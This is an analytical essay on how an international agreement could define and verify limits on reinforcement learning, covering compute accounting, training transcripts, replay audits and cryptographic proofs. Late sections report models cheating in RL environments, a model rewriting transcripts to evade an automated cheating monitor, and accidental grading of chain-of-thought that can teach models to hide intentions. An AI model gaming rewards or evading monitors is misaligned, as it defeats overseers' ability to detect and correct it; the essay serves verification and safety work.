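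A student model can acquire much of what a teacher model learned through RL without doing any RL itself. *Deep Research* lists training a weaker model on correct solutions from a stronger one as a main type of supervised fine-tuning. The student's code, loss function and training run may all be the same as in pure imitation learning.

The word "imitation" doesn't help exclude this. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis allow the imitated expert to be "human or otherwise", and they count inverse RL as imitation learning. In inverse RL, a program infers what reward an expert seems to be pursuing, and a developer can then use standard RL to train a model to pursue that reward. An agreement that permitted "imitation learning" on this definition would therefore permit some RL. Cohen's exemption covers only imitations of humans. It needs to be this narrow for his purposes, because a faithful copy of a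 dangerous planner would presumably be dangerous too.

### Five rules tested on these cases

We assume that the parties want to stop experiential RL without restricting the imitation of human work. The table shows how well five simple rules, and one with a quantity limit, would meet that goal.

| Rule | What it wrongly allows | What it wrongly forbids | Evidence an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
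| Algorithm name: no method called RL | Expert iteration, reward-conditioned training, DPO on machine-checked answers, distillation from an RL-trained teacher | RL that only reproduces a given human text | The developer's description of its methods, and code to check it against |
| Loss function: only plain next-token prediction | Expert iteration, reward-conditioned training, distillation from an RL-trained teacher | DPO on pairs of human-written answers | The training code, and proof that this code ran |
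| Author: only text that people wrote | Rewarding a model's own reasoning when it predicts human text, unless the rule covers text generated during training | Synthetic textbooks, and distillation from a teacher that only imitated people | The origin of all training text |
| Outcome selection: no model-written attempts that an outcome score selected, weighted or labelled | Distillation from an RL-trained teacher, unless the rule covers the teacher's training | Removing synthetic code that fails to run | Generation logs, scores, filtering code and rejected attempts |
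| Task length: no training on tasks above a set number of steps | Large-scale RL on short problems | Imitation of records of long human projects | Task definitions, and logs of how long attempts lasted |
| Outcome selection with a cap on quantity | Small runs that bring large gains | Very large filtering jobs on synthetic text | The same records as for outcome selection, plus a running count for the model and its ancestors |

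A rule based on the method's name is the weakest, since the developer chooses the name. A whitelist like the one in the MIRI draft is safer because it forbids anything unlisted by default. But the list would almost certainly include supervised fine-tuning, and allowing that would also allow expert iteration, so the entry for supervised fine-tuning would need conditions on the data.

An inspector can read the loss function in the training code, but a rule that permits all supervised losses would also permit forms of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues designed NFT as a supervised method that learns from failures, then proved that its gradient equals GRPO's when the attempts come from the current model. *Q-SFT* recasts Q-learning, a different branch of RL, as a modified form of supervised fine-tuning. A rule that permits only plain next-token prediction would exclude both methods but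 still allow expert iteration, which differs from imitation only in its data. *UFT* (2025) describes some supervised methods for reasoning as using solutions that people wrote and others as using the model's own attempts that reached the right answer.

Requiring human authors would address that difference directly, but few developers would accept the rule. It would forbid all synthetic pretraining text, even harmless rewrites such as an encyclopedia article turned into questions and answers.

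A limit on task length most closely matches Cohen's concern about long-term planning. It might work well as an additional limit, but it would not be enough on its own. The parties would have to agree on what counts as a step, because a hard mathematics problem can be one task with one answer and still require thousands of tokens of reasoning. A developer could also do unlimited RL on short tasks, and some of what the model learned might carry over to long ones.

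Outcome selection is the best of the five because it describes what makes experiential RL different. In the table, "selected" covers expert iteration, "weighted" covers conventional RL, and "labelled" covers reward-conditioned training and DPO on checked answers. The rule also needs the words "model-written" because Qin and Springenberg's argument applies to any curated examples. Without that qualification, the rule could forbid training on a collection of prize-winning human essays.

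The rule still needs to cover the teacher's training as well as the student's, which means tracing where the imitated text came from. It also needs a clause on whether human preferences count as outcomes. A model trained on people's comparisons of answers, even comparisons of tone that seem harmless, can replace those people as the scorer. The simplest solution is probably to treat every automatic score as an outcome score and rely on the quantity limit to exempt small uses.

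### Adding a quantity limit

Under such a limit, a developer could train a model on its own filtered outputs, up to a fixed number of tokens. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor the MIRI draft proposes this limit, but rough arithmetic shows what it would involve.

The parties would first have to decide which tokens count toward the allowance. In the example, the developer scored 1,000 attempts and kept 200. If only the kept text counts, a developer who filters more strictly uses less of the allowance while selecting more strongly for success. Counting all 1,000 scored attempts avoids this and also treats conventional RL, which learns from failures, the same way as expert iteration.

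The level of the cap is harder to set. The K2 Team's tool-use run took about 3 billion tokens. The training runs by Chen and colleagues lasted about 5,000 steps of 512 answers each, or about 2.6 billion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer. A cap meant to stop runs of this size would have to be lower, perhaps 1 billion tokens. A cap aimed only at frontier developers' much larger runs could be higher, but those developers don't publish the figures negotiators would need to set it.

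Synthetic pretraining text makes a cap on scored tokens harder to set. The K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens are more than 3,000 times the size of its tool-use run. A developer that filtered wrong answers out of even 1% of that text would have scored 100 billion tokens, which exceeds any cap in the low billions. A cap high enough to allow this would also allow more than 30 runs the size of the K2 Team's tool-use run. It would be better to give routine filtering of pretraining text its own allowance, provided the text comes from a fixed, declared model and the developer doesn't repeat the cycle with the improved model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) draws much the same distinction on technical grounds, between a finite pool of attempts from the base model and an unlimited supply from a model that keeps improving.

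The count would also have to be cumulative. The K2 Team merged five experts into one model, and all five runs should count toward that model's total. If the count reset with each new version, a developer could stay under the cap at every release and still do a great deal of RL over a few years.

All this depends on records that a developer has little reason to keep, especially records of failed attempts. Fine-tuning on 200 successes uses the same code and texts whether they were the only attempts or the best of 100,000. But generating 100,000 attempts takes 500 times as much computation as generating 200 of similar length, and that chip time has still been used even if the developer deletes the failures.

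## What compute accounting shows and what it misses

Compute accounting is meant to catch traces such as chip time spent on deleted attempts. A verifier checks whether the declared uses of a set of chips add up to all the work those chips could have done. This works well for finding large undeclared training runs, but it provides very little evidence about whether a declared run used imitation or RL.

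### Balancing the books

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting in three steps. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier checks the register, for example by re-running some of the declared jobs. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

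Compute accounting fails if the prover owns chips the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore proposes tracking chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would examine a random sample each year to confirm that the prover still has them. Nobody has built such a system, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the mechanisms they review to need years of research before they are ready.

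Suppose a company has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the chips achieve half their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 56 million chip-hours, so the company could hardly hide a run that size in even a roughly accurate register. But if the declared uses cover 99% of the total, 2.16 million chip-hours remain unexplained. At the same speed, that is enough for 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

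Getting to 99% would be hard. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out three ways of doing the sums, two of which depend on physical measurements such as power use. The simplest compares the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

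Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation, and the verifier has to estimate it. If the verifier assumes 50%, a declared run of 10^24 FLOP should take 561,000 H100-hours. An honest company that only managed 40% would have used 701,000 and couldn't explain 140,000 of them. A company that reached 60% would have 94,000 hours to spare. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That would reduce false alarms, but the verifier would still be uncertain how much the best engineers can achieve.

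### One total, three kinds of training

A FLOP total doesn't show which training method was used, because imitation and RL use the same kind of arithmetic. Let N be the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token (many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time). Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, because it also requires calculating how to change each weight. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same approximations. A token that the model both generates and trains on therefore takes about 8N FLOP.

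With 10^24 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens of imitation or 1.25 trillion tokens of RL. The table compares three runs that each use exactly that much compute. The chip-hour figures are based on the assumption that H100s reach 50% of peak speed in training and 10% in generation. The 10% figure is only illustrative.

| Split of FLOP | Imitation tokens | RL tokens | RL attempts, at 10,000 tokens each | H100-hours |
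|---|---|---|---|---|
| All imitation | 1.67 trillion | None | None | 561,000 |
| 90% imitation, 10% RL | 1.5 trillion | 125 billion | 12.5 million | 617,000 |
| 50% imitation, 50% RL | 833 billion | 625 billion | 62.5 million | 842,000 |

A verifier who knew the exact total FLOP could not tell these runs apart. Their chip-hours differ because generation is slow. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips are often idle while data arrives from memory. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. In this example, the half-RL run takes 50% more chip time than pure imitation.

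The extra hours give an inspector a reason to ask for the records, but they are only weak evidence of RL. Poorly tuned training would also use extra hours, and at 10% RL the difference is smaller than the error from misjudging utilisation by a few percentage points.

The 8N figure is also a minimum. Some RL programs run a second, older copy of the model to stop the new one drifting too far, which adds another 2N. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) also counts the compute used for scoring, which matters when another large model does the grading.

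Heavy filtering can take far more compute than any of these. If a developer keeps one attempt in 500, as with 200 successes out of 100,000, each token used for training takes 1,000N FLOP to find and 6N FLOP to train on. The fine-tuning run would look tiny on its own, but the search for good attempts would still appear in the register. Compute accounting helps most with expert iteration in such cases. However, the search might be recorded as ordinary service to customers, and the total would be the same either way.

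### How much computing RL has taken

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the most detailed figures for a well-known model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to its V3 base model. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China), or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 itself took about 80 more hours, and preparing its fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total was roughly 147,000 chip-hours.

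For comparison, V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours to train, according to the DeepSeek-V3 paper as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The later work on both models added only about 5% to that. Yet R1-Zero's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its training run. The 94,000 spare hours in the utilisation example would almost have been enough for that run.

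RL's share looks even smaller when measured in FLOP. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or about 5.3 million attempts. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, which is a guess, the run took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, so R1-Zero added about 0.5% in FLOP but 3.6% in chip-hours. Each chip-hour of RL did roughly a seventh as much useful arithmetic as a chip-hour of V3's training. A rule limiting RL to 2% of training compute would have banned this run if compute was measured in chip-hours and allowed it if measured in FLOP.

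Published totals are too rough to fill the gap. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1. Subtracting V3's total leaves 10^24 FLOP for all later training. That is dozens of times more than the R1-Zero calculation suggests, but most of the difference is probably due to rounding.

R1 is now an old model, and newer disclosures cover smaller models or single stages. *Glasseek* (2026) reports training a search agent with 9 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours, while RL took about 1,536, more than six times as many, for just 12,800 attempts. In the K2 Team's flagship, fine-tuning took longer than RL, so an inspector has no standard ratio for spotting an odd declaration.

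Research on the best division of compute doesn't provide one either. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls. Both results come from settings very different from a frontier company's. The first paper also finds that performance barely changes near the best split, so a developer could move some way from it without losing much.

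OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the share of compute they spend on RL. If RL took 20% of a 10^26 FLOP project, it would use at least 11 million H100-hours, about 5% of the quarterly capacity of a company with 100,000 H100s. Compute accounts accurate to within 1% would reveal an undeclared run of that size, but detecting one the size of R1-Zero would require accuracy to within 0.05%.

### A separate limit on RL

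The parties could give RL its own allowance in FLOP. An obvious candidate is 10^23, the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that limit would allow about 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens, more than six times as many as R1-Zero made. To forbid a second R1-Zero, the parties would have to set the limit around 1.5 × 10^22, close to the level at which the draft only starts to require permission.

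The number of attempts also depends on what counts:

- If only the updates count, at 6N per token, the same allowance permits 45 million attempts.
- If generation counts too, it permits 34 million.
- If the older copy of the model counts as well, it permits 27 million.

Scher and colleagues count RL as a training run but don't say whether that includes generating the model's attempts. As with a cap on tokens, the simplest fix is to count everything, including discarded attempts.

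Limiting the number of rollouts instead would need equally careful drafting. DeepSeek uses "rollout" for a batch of 8,192 outputs, so by that definition R1-Zero needed only 650 rollouts. A FLOP limit has a different drawback because it allows small models more attempts. A model with 3.7 billion active parameters could make 340 million attempts with 10^23 FLOP. A sensible agreement might cap both FLOP and scored tokens.

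Compute is harder to account for when a single update mixes training methods. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* includes in its compute comparison the imitation data that the developers mix into RL updates. That is reasonable for comparing how much compute is used, but a legal limit would need a rule for dividing each update's compute between RL and imitation. Counting the whole update as RL would be easy to check and would discourage mixing. It would be fairer to count only the tokens the model generated, but this would require a record of where every token came from.

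Existing laws include this later training in their totals. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning and RL along with the original run. The EU's AI Act also uses a cumulative total, and its recitals include computation from activities meant to improve a model before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That wording seems broad enough to cover rollouts. Neither law sets a separate threshold for RL, so all three runs in the table would count the same.

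Wilhelm wants researchers to report total FLOP and how they divided it among model size, generation, learning and feedback. Inspectors could use the same breakdown. If a developer trains on everything it generates, generation should take about a third as many FLOP as the updates. A much higher ratio of generation to updates would suggest that the developer discarded many attempts, and inspectors could ask to see those attempts.

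The breakdown is still only a declaration. Shavit lists the fraction of training steps that used RL among the things a verifier could learn, but the evidence would be the prover's detailed record of the run. He also gives an example of a mixed rule, under which a model that had received more than a set amount of RL on writing code could not exceed a set score on certain tests. The verifier can use compute accounting to find out which runs need such records and roughly how large each run was.

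### Runs too small to find

Small training runs are hard to catch through chip inspections as well as through compute accounting. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must examine to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For a prover with 100,000 chips, a run of about 10^26 FLOP requires 60 inspections a year, while a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, requires 24,300. Putting 10^23 FLOP into his formula gives about 76,000 a year, or three inspections for every four chips. Even then, his guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold.

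At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, a single company would need 76 inspectors. He expects the same approach to work worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, with a staff about the size of the international nuclear inspectorate.

Baker and colleagues analyze only uses of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months provide 2.9 million chip-hours, about 20 times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together. They accept this limit partly because closer monitoring would intrude on ordinary users. They also note that small uses could fall within the margins of error of physical sensors.

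The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from registration. The drafters estimate that a cluster of that size would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. At that rate, it would reach 10^23 FLOP, the whole post-training allowance, in 73 days.

Those assumptions are generous for RL. Based on FLOP alone, 16 chips could repeat R1-Zero in about 12 days, but at the pace DeepSeek achieved, they would need 264 days. Memory is another obstacle, since 16 H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes and the K2 Team's flagship takes up 758 before training adds its own data. Small models have neither problem. *Glasseek*'s entire RL run would take four days on 16 chips like the ones its developers used. Undeclared clusters are therefore a serious gap in any rule that covers small specialised agents, but a much smaller one in a rule that covers only the largest models.

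Someone could also link many small clusters for a secret training run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft did not adequately address this, and adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per undeclared cluster. It estimates that a secret frontier-scale run would then need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. MIRI expects such a network to be almost impossible to keep secret, since it would have tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians.

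That argument is persuasive for pretraining a frontier model from scratch, but less so for RL on an existing model. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 chip-hours, which 47 chips could supply in 90 days, and a handful of people could look after that many chips.

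## Auditing training code, data and checkpoints

An inspector can use compute accounts to find a training run, but can learn what method it used only from the run's records. A full set of these records, called a training transcript, contains the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The inspector demands the transcript and has the developer commit to it, so that nobody can revise it later. The inspector then reads the parts that describe the method and replays a sample of the run to check whether the declared training produces the declared weights. Researchers have tried this on small models trained by imitation, but reinforcement learning makes almost every step harder.

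### What to demand

| Record | What it tells an auditor | Does it reveal RL directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | How each update uses the data, including any multiplier on the loss | Yes for conventional RL, no for fine-tuning on filtered attempts |
| Training data, in order | What the model learned from, and when | Only if the developer labels model-written attempts |
| Reward functions | What earned a high score | Yes |
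| Task environments | What the model practised, and for how many steps | Usually, though developers also use environments for testing |
| Rollout logs | Every attempt, its score, and whether the developer trained on it | Yes |
| Optimiser states | Running averages that the next update depends on | No |
| Checkpoints | The weights at intervals during the run | No |

For a rule based on outcome selection, the auditor most needs the reward functions and rollout logs. The training code alone would not expose expert iteration, so to detect it, the auditor also needs the filtering code and the rejected attempts.

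An auditor needs both checkpoints and optimiser states to replay training, but cannot tell just by reading them whether RL was used. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses both to calculate the next change to that weight. An auditor who had the weights but not the averages would get a different result from the same data.

A developer that claims to have done no RL will have no rollout logs to hand over, but missing logs don't prove the claim. The auditor therefore needs an unbroken training transcript from the random starting weights to the finished model, since any gap could contain an RL stage. Models trained before an agreement may have no such transcript, so their audits can only start from an agreed checkpoint.

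### Fixing the record in advance

A developer could write a false transcript after training, so the auditor needs the developer to commit to its code and data before training starts. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer can hand over the fingerprints before training and reveal the files only during the audit.

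Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fingerprints for a second purpose as well. They combine the hashes of all the training examples into a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is the hash function, the d's are the examples, and r is a random number that the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later swaps a single example, the seed and the whole order change, so the real checkpoints would no longer fit the declared sequence.

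This arrangement also stops a developer from designing examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. The developer would need to know the weights at the point when each example is used, and it can't know them before the data are fixed.

In RL, the model writes its attempts during the run, and the developer always has the current weights when it decides which attempts to train on. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to RL for this reason. They extend it to data that arrive in successive batches, with a new seed for each batch, and an agreement could borrow that idea. The developer would commit at the start to the tasks, the reward code and the first checkpoint, and then hash each batch of attempts before training on it. This would prevent anyone from rewriting the logs afterwards, but it would not show that the developer chose the attempts honestly.

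A commitment also proves only that a record existed on a certain date. Shavit's monitoring scheme links the record to the hardware by having chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. The developer would have to produce a matching transcript for every snapshot inspectors find, so weights with no transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run.

### What to read

Reading the reward code and the task environments is probably the most productive part of the audit, because a competent engineer can see from them what the training rewards. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic checked whether tasks in its own RL environments encouraged the model to pursue goals extending broadly into the real world, and whether gaining power or resources would help the model score well. No environment scored highly on either measure,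 and staff reviewed the highest scorers by hand. Both checks address something close to Cohen's worry about long-term planning agents, and an outside inspector could run them on the same files.

Anthropic's main review of its environments was less reassuring. The company looked for flaws such as ways to earn a reward without doing the task, and found and fixed many, but it acknowledges that some faulty environments got into training anyway. An inspector with less time and less knowledge of the code would probably miss more.

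Rollout logs are too long for people to read. R1-Zero alone made about 5.3 million attempts. Anthropic has automated monitors read its RL attempts, and it tested a key part of this system on known examples of cheating. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to meet the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the transcripts that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite never pushed a transcript's detection rate below that threshold. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model pushed the rate below the threshold for about 40% of the cheats tested.

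Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically adversarial for its own purposes, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. The test is closer to what an inspector would normally face, since a dishonest developer would have a strong incentive to edit its logs to hide violations. Inspectors should therefore keep their monitoring software secret and require the developer to hash the logs as the run produces them.

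### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues first proposed replay in *Proof-of-learning* (2021) as a way to settle who owns a model. Choi and colleagues describe and build on that paper. Someone who claims to have trained a model gives the verifier the checkpoints, data and settings. The verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next on the declared data, then compares the resulting weights with the declared ones.

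The comparison needs a scale, because a small difference matters more if the weights barely moved. The verifier therefore calculates:

replay error = distance between replayed and declared weights / average distance travelled

The "average distance travelled" is the mean of the distances the weights moved in the replay and in the declared run. The segment passes if the error is below an agreed tolerance. A tolerance that is too tight fails honest developers whose hardware behaves slightly differently, but loosening it too far lets false segments pass.

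Other researchers soon found ways to produce false transcripts that passed. The original scheme was also designed only to stop a cheat who uses less computation than the real training took. That makes sense for an ownership claim, since a thief wants to avoid the computation of training, but a government hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which requires the check to hold against any forgery that is computationally feasible.

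### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to apply to every segment, with replay kept for the suspicious ones. They found a useful regularity in how language models learn. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. They measure it for each example as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

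If the transcript is true, the model's memorisation of each segment's data should jump at the checkpoint saved straight after that segment. The verifier can test this without doing any training by measuring the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts a text, on a small random sample of the data.

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. Training took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The jump appeared where they expected it. They found the same pattern in the Pythia models, whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer at 1 billion weights than at 70 million.

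The test takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting replays. The verifier calculates the loss about four times for 1% of the data, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text (4 × 1% / 3).

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol against several kinds of false transcript:

- **Joined runs.** The transcript starts with one run and continues with another, which conceals what the second run did earlier. The weights jump abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the data declared before it.
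- **Invented checkpoints.** Intermediate weights that no training produced can look smooth when plotted, but they fail the memorisation test even on 1% of the data.
- **Missing data.** The developer skips some of the examples it declared. The test picked this up at the smallest level tried, 5% of a segment.
- **Undeclared data.** The developer trains on extra examples and leaves them out. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the verifier has no copy of the extra text to test. Replay did detect it, both when the additions were 50% more web text and when they were 5% of computer code.

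Detecting undeclared data matters most for verifying a ban on RL, because a developer that broke the ban would need to hide the rollouts, but this is where the protocol is weakest. Choi and colleagues say it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments. It would also miss very small direct changes to the weights, and misreported settings might mask larger changes.

Memorisation also appears weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less. RL usually comes late, so the memorisation test may well be less informative during RL, although nobody has measured this for the large RL runs of 2026.

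An honest developer can fail some of these tests too. For example, merging experts, as the K2 Team did, makes the weights jump much as joining two runs does. In that case, the inspector should repeat the merge.

### How many segments to replay

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier replays n segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

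If 2% of segments are false and the verifier replays 150 at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/f replays, where f is the fraction of segments that are false, so if 1% are false the verifier needs about 300.

The calculation assumes that the verifier chooses the segments after the developer has committed to the transcript, and that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If replay exposes only half of the false segments replayed, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%.

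The number of replays needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so dividing the run into many short segments reduces the compute an audit takes. R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps and took 101,000 chip-hours. With a checkpoint after every step, 150 replays would take about 1,460 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the run. With a checkpoint every ten steps, they would take 14,600 chip-hours.

Short segments require many checkpoints, which take up a lot of storage. One checkpoint of the K2 Team's flagship model takes 758 gigabytes, so saving 10,400 of them would take 7.9 petabytes. Adding the optimiser's two averages for each weight would triple that, if the developer stored them at the same precision. Choi and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a way to reduce storage. The developer would keep widely spaced checkpoints, then rerun any segment the verifier picks and save more closely spaced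 checkpoints for the verifier to check.

Random sampling is poor at finding a violation confined to one place. If one of 1,040 segments is false, replaying 150 at random has only a 14% chance of including it, so the verifier also has to choose some segments because they look odd. A segment is worth checking if the weights or the loss change suddenly, or if the declared work doesn't explain the chip-hours.

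### What reinforcement learning adds

A verifier can separately check how an RL step generates attempts, scores them and updates the weights. If the attempts and scores were saved, replaying the update is no harder than replaying a step of imitation learning. Most of the difficulty is in checking the generation and scoring.

The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Recording the random numbers helps, but a tiny numerical difference can occasionally change a token, and all the text after it may then differ. A verifier who regenerated an attempt of 10,000 tokens could therefore get a different text even if the developer was honest.

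Checking the text that the developer recorded is easier than generating it again. TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, uses this approach to check whether AI services run the model they advertise. As the model generates text, the software saves a compact fingerprint of the largest values in one of the model's internal layers. The verifier later runs the finished text through the declared model and compares the values, allowing for small differences. Because the text already exists, the verifier can process all its tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. Small errors also don't accumulate, because both calculations use the same recorded text.

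Under an agreement on training methods, this would help catch a developer that declared some permitted RL but secretly trained on attempts written by another model. It would not reveal attempts that the developer generated and left out of the log. Those might show up only as unexplained chip time.

Scoring is repeatable when the reward is a fixed program, such as a set of tests. It is less repeatable when another language model does the grading, as in part of the K2 Team's work. The auditor then also needs the grader's weights and instructions. If the developer was training the grader during the run, the auditor needs a checkpoint of it for every stage.

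The tasks may also have changed. An agent that searched the web in March may get different pages if it repeats the search in October. Developers can log every reply from the environment, and a verifier can replay the update from those logs. But the verifier then has to trust that the replies are real or keep a frozen copy of the environment. Keeping a copy is easy for a software task in a sealed container, but close to impossible for an agent that used live websites.

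### Whether exact replay is possible

Even a replay of ordinary imitation may not produce identical weights, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times.

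Choi and colleagues treat this noise as unavoidable and allow a tolerance for it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh eliminated it in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by computing at higher precision than they needed, rounding at agreed points and recording how values near a rounding boundary were rounded. They obtained identical weights on different types of GPU, though the largest language model they tested was GPT-2.

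The two positions are closer than they sound. The noise comes from hardware and software choices, and engineers can remove it if they accept some loss of speed and do a lot of careful work. No one has shown that a frontier developer could do this across 100,000 chips. Large RL runs add a complication because generation and training often happen at the same time, and the next update may depend on which attempts finish first. A log of the order in which the attempts arrived would be essential.

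Exact replay would be very useful to a verifier because it would rule out the small undeclared changes to the weights that any tolerance allows. It would also end arguments over whether a mismatch was cheating or noise. But an agreement shouldn't wait for exact replay, because checking within a tolerance is enough to catch large amounts of undeclared training, which is presumably the violation the parties would fear most.

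### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these checks require somebody to see the developer's secrets. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who can be trusted with the data, code and weights, and suggest that the two sides could run the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both trust. Rival governments might find such a cluster hard to arrange.

A cryptographic alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer show a verifier that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the inputs. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built such a system for supervised fine-tuning. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the training settings, then proves for each training step that it used examples from that dataset and updated the weights by the declared formula. The system combines the proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes,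 which a verifier can check in less than 200 milliseconds.

Producing the proofs is much slower, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. One of the datasets has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps of 64 examples each. Proving these steps one after another would take 15 to 27 hours, which is tolerable for a small fine-tuning job. The developer can also work on several proofs at once.

The computation needed for a proof depends more on how many weights are trained than on the size of the model. Akgül and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, their smaller add-on has about 65,500 trainable values instead of 16.8 million. Pretraining and RL that updates a whole frontier model train far more values, so these results don't extend to them. The system also replaces some arithmetic with approximations that are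 easier to prove, which made the models slightly worse at predicting text.

Akgül and colleagues explain how the same approach could cover DPO, which learns from stored pairs of answers. Conventional RL would be harder, because a complete proof would have to cover generating and scoring answers as well as updating the model. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are more useful to a company that wants to certify a modest fine-tuning job than to an inspector of frontier training.

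### A rule that companies broke by accident

There has been one real test of whether developers know what their own training did. Reasoning models write out their thinking, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal that a model intends to cheat or deceive, so researchers want it to stay candid. If the grader, the program or model that assigns rewards, has access to it, training may teach the reasoning model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the chain of thought away from their graders. This is a fairly simple, voluntary rule on training methods.

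Both companies broke it without noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. The error affected office work, tasks that involved using a computer through its screen, and some science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

This was not the first such incident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that showed graders Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Anthropic's August 2026 report put the exposure at 2.7% of episodes or more for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos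 5, and the company was aiming for less than 0.1%, according to the brokerage news site Webull.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, partly because the models' reasoning was so frank about their intention to misbehave. OpenAI then found that it had made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI built an automatic detector for training that graded reasoning and ran it over past runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it is unclear whether that is 1.5% of the whole RL run or of only part of it. Candid reasoning in the finished models was therefore not a reliable sign that OpenAI had kept reasoning out of training.

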